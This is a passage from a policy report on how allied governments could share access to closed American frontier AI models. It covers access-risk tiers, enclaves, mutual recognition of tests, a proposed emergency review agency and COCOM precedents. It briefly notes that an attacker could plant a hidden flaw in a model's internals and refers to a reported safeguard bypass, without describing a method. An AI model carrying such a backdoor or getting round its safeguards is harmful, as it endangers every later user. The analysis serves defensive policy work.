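| Sending queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run it | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Query access carries a medium risk of theft because it includes distillation. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. They find that access to the computers is the hardest to detect and revoke.

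The matrix leaves out government testers and its ratings are only indicative, but it suggests a sensible way to divide access among allied states. A cyber-security agency that checks code needs only to query a version of the model with fewer refusals. A testing institute may need to read some of the model's internals. Hardly any ally needs to change them, so an agreement could offer query access fairly widely and leave the most dangerous access to separate negotiation.

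Most of the security measures that Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary. Users would log in with physical security keys, accounts would expire automatically, staff with access would be screened, and the developer would assess an organisation's security before giving it access. Session logging, in which the developer keeps and reviews a record of what users do, would be harder for an allied agency to accept. It helps the developer catch a thief, but it also lets an American company see an ally's weak points. CERT-In limited its Mythos tests for that reason.

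A possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for protecting weights. An ally could run a model in an enclave in its own data centre without being able to copy it. The developer would not see the ally's questions, but would also lose its best way of noticing misuse. The agreement could require the ally to keep the logs and let a joint team inspect them after a suspected leak. If an attacker broke into the enclave, however, the supplier could permanently lose control of the model, so this option suits few users beyond a small number of national agencies.

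Rules against onward transfer would limit access to named organisations and ban them from sharing accounts or collecting the model's answers to train another model. Such rules need technical safeguards, as Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 shows. Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and someone soon published the full weights on a file-sharing network. Meta could use a contract to assign blame, but not to get the model back. The rules work better when organisations can only send queries to a model, because the supplier can close their accounts. Members would also have to report a breach within a fixed number of hours, to warn their partners before the same attacker reached them.

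### Joint testing and mutual recognition

Governments could accept one another's security evaluations of AI models instead of each testing every model. Rasser (2026) proposes this as a first step in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. Governments would then agree on common test standards, and only much later align their export controls. Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

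The order makes sense because recognising a test is easier for a government than changing its export law. Rasser compares the benefits to those of FedRAMP, the American scheme that lets many federal agencies rely on one security approval of a cloud service. If Japan accepted an American review of a model, the developer would not have to go through a second review in Japan, and Japanese buyers would know that someone had checked the model.

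Rasser would build on an existing network of testing bodies from ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. He thinks most allied bodies lack the computing power, access to models and security-cleared staff to review a frontier model on their own. But his own figures show that the United States needs help too. CAISI, the American testing centre, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

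Recognising another country's reviews could also create problems. If every government accepts the same test, none of them will catch the flaws it misses. A country that recognises a foreign review also gives up some control over what its citizens use, and the EU may not accept an American certificate as proof that a model complies with European law. Allies would therefore need to see the findings and repeat some of the tests. Scott and Pan want Washington and London to share their evaluation results with other countries and to build a system for exchanging security findings in real time.

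With such a system, AISI and CAISI could test new models together, which would settle their governments' dispute over who tests them first. Washington could still ask AISI to keep a dangerous finding secret until American and allied agencies had fixed their systems.

### Withdrawal, appeal and penalties

Rasser mainly proposes that Congress create an American agency to review every frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to get independent confirmation and publish a written decision within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The government would have to prove its case, and a court could review the result.

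The agency's response would depend on what it found.

| Finding | Response in Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release with conditions, fewer users and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
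| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other departments |

Critics doubt that anyone can review a frontier model in three days. Rasser answers that the agency would check one specific claim against results from its earlier review, which takes much less time than starting over. This is convincing when someone reports a bypass in a known model, but if the concern is something nobody tested before release, the agency would have no earlier results to compare it with.

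His proposal mainly protects American companies. For allies to benefit, an agreement would have to require the agency to warn their governments when it opened an emergency review and to show the evidence to officials with security clearance. Approved defenders would keep their access during the review unless they were the suspected source of the problem. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend including notice and transition periods in contracts, but these can't protect customers when the law forbids the company to serve them.

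Allies would also need a way to appeal American national-security orders, since a foreign ministry might struggle to get a hearing on one in an American court. The agreement could let the ministry submit evidence to the agency that issued the order and ask a panel of member governments for a second opinion. The United States would be very unlikely to let the panel overrule it. But even a panel that could only publish its opinion would embarrass the United States if its case were weak, and would give other members a shared basis for responding.

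The supplier can easily punish a careless user by suspending the organisation, or the whole country if its government covered up a breach. Punishing the United States is much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest "fallback purchase rights", which could entitle an ally to buy a replacement if the supplier cut it off. The agreement could also release members from some of their own promises if Washington withdrew access without following the procedure, but this would deter Washington only if it wanted what they had promised.

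### What allies can offer or withhold

The Netherlands has the strongest position because ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Japan makes other equipment and materials that chip factories need. Both countries could refuse to supply the factories that make American AI chips, but this would hurt their own companies and the whole industry, so Washington might not believe the threat.

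They could more plausibly stop helping Washington restrict sales to China. That would cost their companies nothing and might increase sales. But it would also strengthen China, which neither government wants, and Washington could retaliate. ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from its San Diego factory, so each side can harm the other.

Allies with large markets can apply a slower form of pressure, as Macron did at Evian when he warned of the cost to American AI companies. Governments have the most direct control over public purchasing, so members could agree to buy frontier AI only from suppliers whose home government had accepted the rules on withdrawal. That would give American companies a reason to lobby for those rules, although Anthropic's commercial interests did not stop the order in June.

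Allies can also offer electricity and sites for data centres, unless Trump carries out his threat to stop American companies from building them abroad.

Testing skill may be the easiest thing to trade. Britain's AISI loses little by sharing a method with CAISI, and the understaffed American centre gains a lot. But Britain would harm itself by withholding safety test results, so its skill gives Washington a reason to cooperate but gives London little to threaten Washington with.

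Few allies have any of these advantages to the same degree as the Netherlands, Japan or Britain. Smaller states would gain most if the allies all bargained together. Chatham House's commentary on Evian proposes that market economies form a permanent alliance without the United States or China, building on ties between the EU and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries that Britain has joined. The alliance could not supply American models, but its members could agree on what to demand and offer before they met Lutnick.

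### What the Cold War and chip controls show

The United States has needed allied consent before. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments coordinated limits on selling military and industrial technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). The committee rested on an informal understanding and could not punish members. Each government applied the common lists of restricted technology through its own laws.

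The Reagan administration's attempt to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 shows the limits of acting alone. The administration extended American sanctions to foreign companies that used American technology or had American owners. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany wanted the pipeline contracts to go ahead and told their companies to honour them. The United States withdrew the sanctions after about five months.

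Governments that agreed to COCOM's export controls did not always enforce them. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control systems. Both Japan and Norway were COCOM members. A government that joins an AI agreement would likewise need inspectors and prosecutors to enforce it.

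Consensus made COCOM acceptable to its members but also slow. Any member could block a change to the control lists, so the rules could only be as strict as the most reluctant government allowed. Exceptional sales also needed every member's approval, so the strictest government could block its allies' trade. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and also works by consensus. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments have adopted some new controls outside the arrangement because its members could not reach consensus on them.

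If an access agreement required unanimity to admit members or withdraw their access, a single government could exclude a rival for reasons unrelated to security or preserve access for a partner that was leaking. A better rule would let the supplier suspend access on its own for 72 hours, but require it to persuade other members or produce written findings before extending the suspension.

When allies impose export controls at different times, the target country can keep buying in the interim, as China did with chipmaking equipment. The United States restricted its own companies' exports to China in October 2022. Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML could still ship some licensed machines until the end of that year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per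 cent in the third. ASML attributed much of the increase to older orders that it could now fill, so stockpiling before the deadline explains only part of it.

CEPA reports that American lawmakers have since introduced a bill to extend restrictions on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines. It quotes researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who say the allied governments are wary of "a US legislative mandate rather than a negotiated arrangement". Passing the bill would give the Netherlands and Japan less reason to cooperate when allies want to trade that cooperation for access to models.

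COCOM is only a partial guide to frontier AI. Its members had to cooperate because several of them made the technology they wanted to keep from the Soviet Union. But the United States can deny allies a closed American model without anyone's help. Allies gain bargaining power only if they make their continued help with chip equipment depend on fair rules for access to models.

The United States has accepted a similar exchange for hardware. In September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived its licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Governments could see which controls they had to adopt to qualify. An AI agreement could do the same with security standards.

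### The June dispute under such an agreement

The table uses the June 2026 order to test these terms. It assumes that Rasser's agency existed and had already reviewed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that allies had the additional rights described above.

| Date | What happened | What the agreement would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 June | Amazon reportedly took its concerns about a bypass to the Treasury secretary, and Commerce issued its order | The agency would have received the evidence, warned allied governments and started a 72-hour review |
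| 15 June | Both models were off as the G7 summit opened | The agency would have announced whether the bypass worked and chosen a temporary remedy |
| 26 June | Lutnick readmitted selected American organisations to Mythos 5 | Approved allied defenders would still have had access |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the restrictions after talks with Anthropic | Independent testers would have checked Anthropic's fixes |
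| Mid-July | Users had no written findings that they could challenge | The agency would have had to publish its findings or let its order lapse |

The agency's decision would have depended on who was right about the bypass. If the bypass revealed only a few minor flaws, as Anthropic claimed, the agency would have ordered a fix and monitoring, and Fable 5 would have stayed available everywhere. If it made a cyber weapon operable, as David Sacks claimed, the agency could have restricted Fable 5 for the public and kept Mythos 5 running for vetted defenders. In the second case, a French hospital might have lost its ordinary account while the French cyber-security agency kept Mythos 5.

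ENISA would have gained most from such an agreement. It would have kept its invitation to use Mythos unless it failed a security check, so it might have been using Mythos 5 in June instead of September.

The agreement would not necessarily have ended the dispute sooner. Rasser counts 18 days from the shutdown to the return of public access, and his agency could keep a temporary order in force for up to a month. Leaving the model on for the first 72 hours would also have given attackers time to use any real bypass. The agency could limit that danger by having the developer immediately block hacking requests from unvetted users, which would interrupt far fewer people than a complete shutdown.

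A public procedure would also have exposed Amazon's mixed interests. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its models and builds competing ones. Rasser wants conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators and funding from Congress rather than from the industry. Amazon's interests do not make its report false, but under these safeguards someone without a stake in the outcome would have had to confirm it.

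### Where an agreement could fail

Washington could add conditions unrelated to security. A president who considers European technology rules unfair could demand changes to them in exchange for access, and the EU has already said it will not negotiate its laws. If the agreement let one member add conditions later, access would again depend on that member's goodwill. Limiting conditions to those that address the risk of leaks would help, but governments can describe almost anything as a matter of security.

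Members could also leave the cost of preventing leaks to others. Suppose ten members would share the $500 million cost of a leak equally, and each could spend $1 million to cut its own chance of causing one from 2 to 1 per cent. Each member's spending would save the group $5 million on average but save that member only $500,000. Every member would therefore prefer not to pay, though all would be better off if everyone paid. Inspections and penalties address this problem. Bargaining creates a similar problem, because the Netherlands would bear most of the retaliation for using ASML as leverage while Portugal enjoyed the same access. Other members would have to promise the Dutch compensation in advance.

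Slow decisions would do more damage in AI than they did in COCOM. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the dispute over Mythos 5, so a committee that approved models one at a time could still be discussing one model when its successor came out. The agreement should therefore cover any model above a stated level of capability and let approved users move to its successor automatically. Technical staff could update the tests, leaving ministers to decide only on membership and serious disputes.

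The most serious danger is that an American president ignores the agreement. A president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor can usually abandon it just as easily. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An ordinary law would be easier to pass than a treaty and harder to discard than an executive agreement, though Trump could veto it even if Democrats controlled both houses.

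The courts may give Congress a reason to act. Legion LegalTech's challenge to the June order relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Rasser writes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. If judges apply the doctrine to AI, the government will need a new law to restrict models in this way, and allies could ask Congress to include their rights in it.

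Even a good law would work slowly against a determined president. If an order lapsed, a developer could legally restore the service but might hesitate if it feared losing government contracts. In June, Anthropic switched off its models within hours, while a court case can take months and a change in Dutch export policy would take months to affect American industry. An ally would still need its own fallback for the first weeks.
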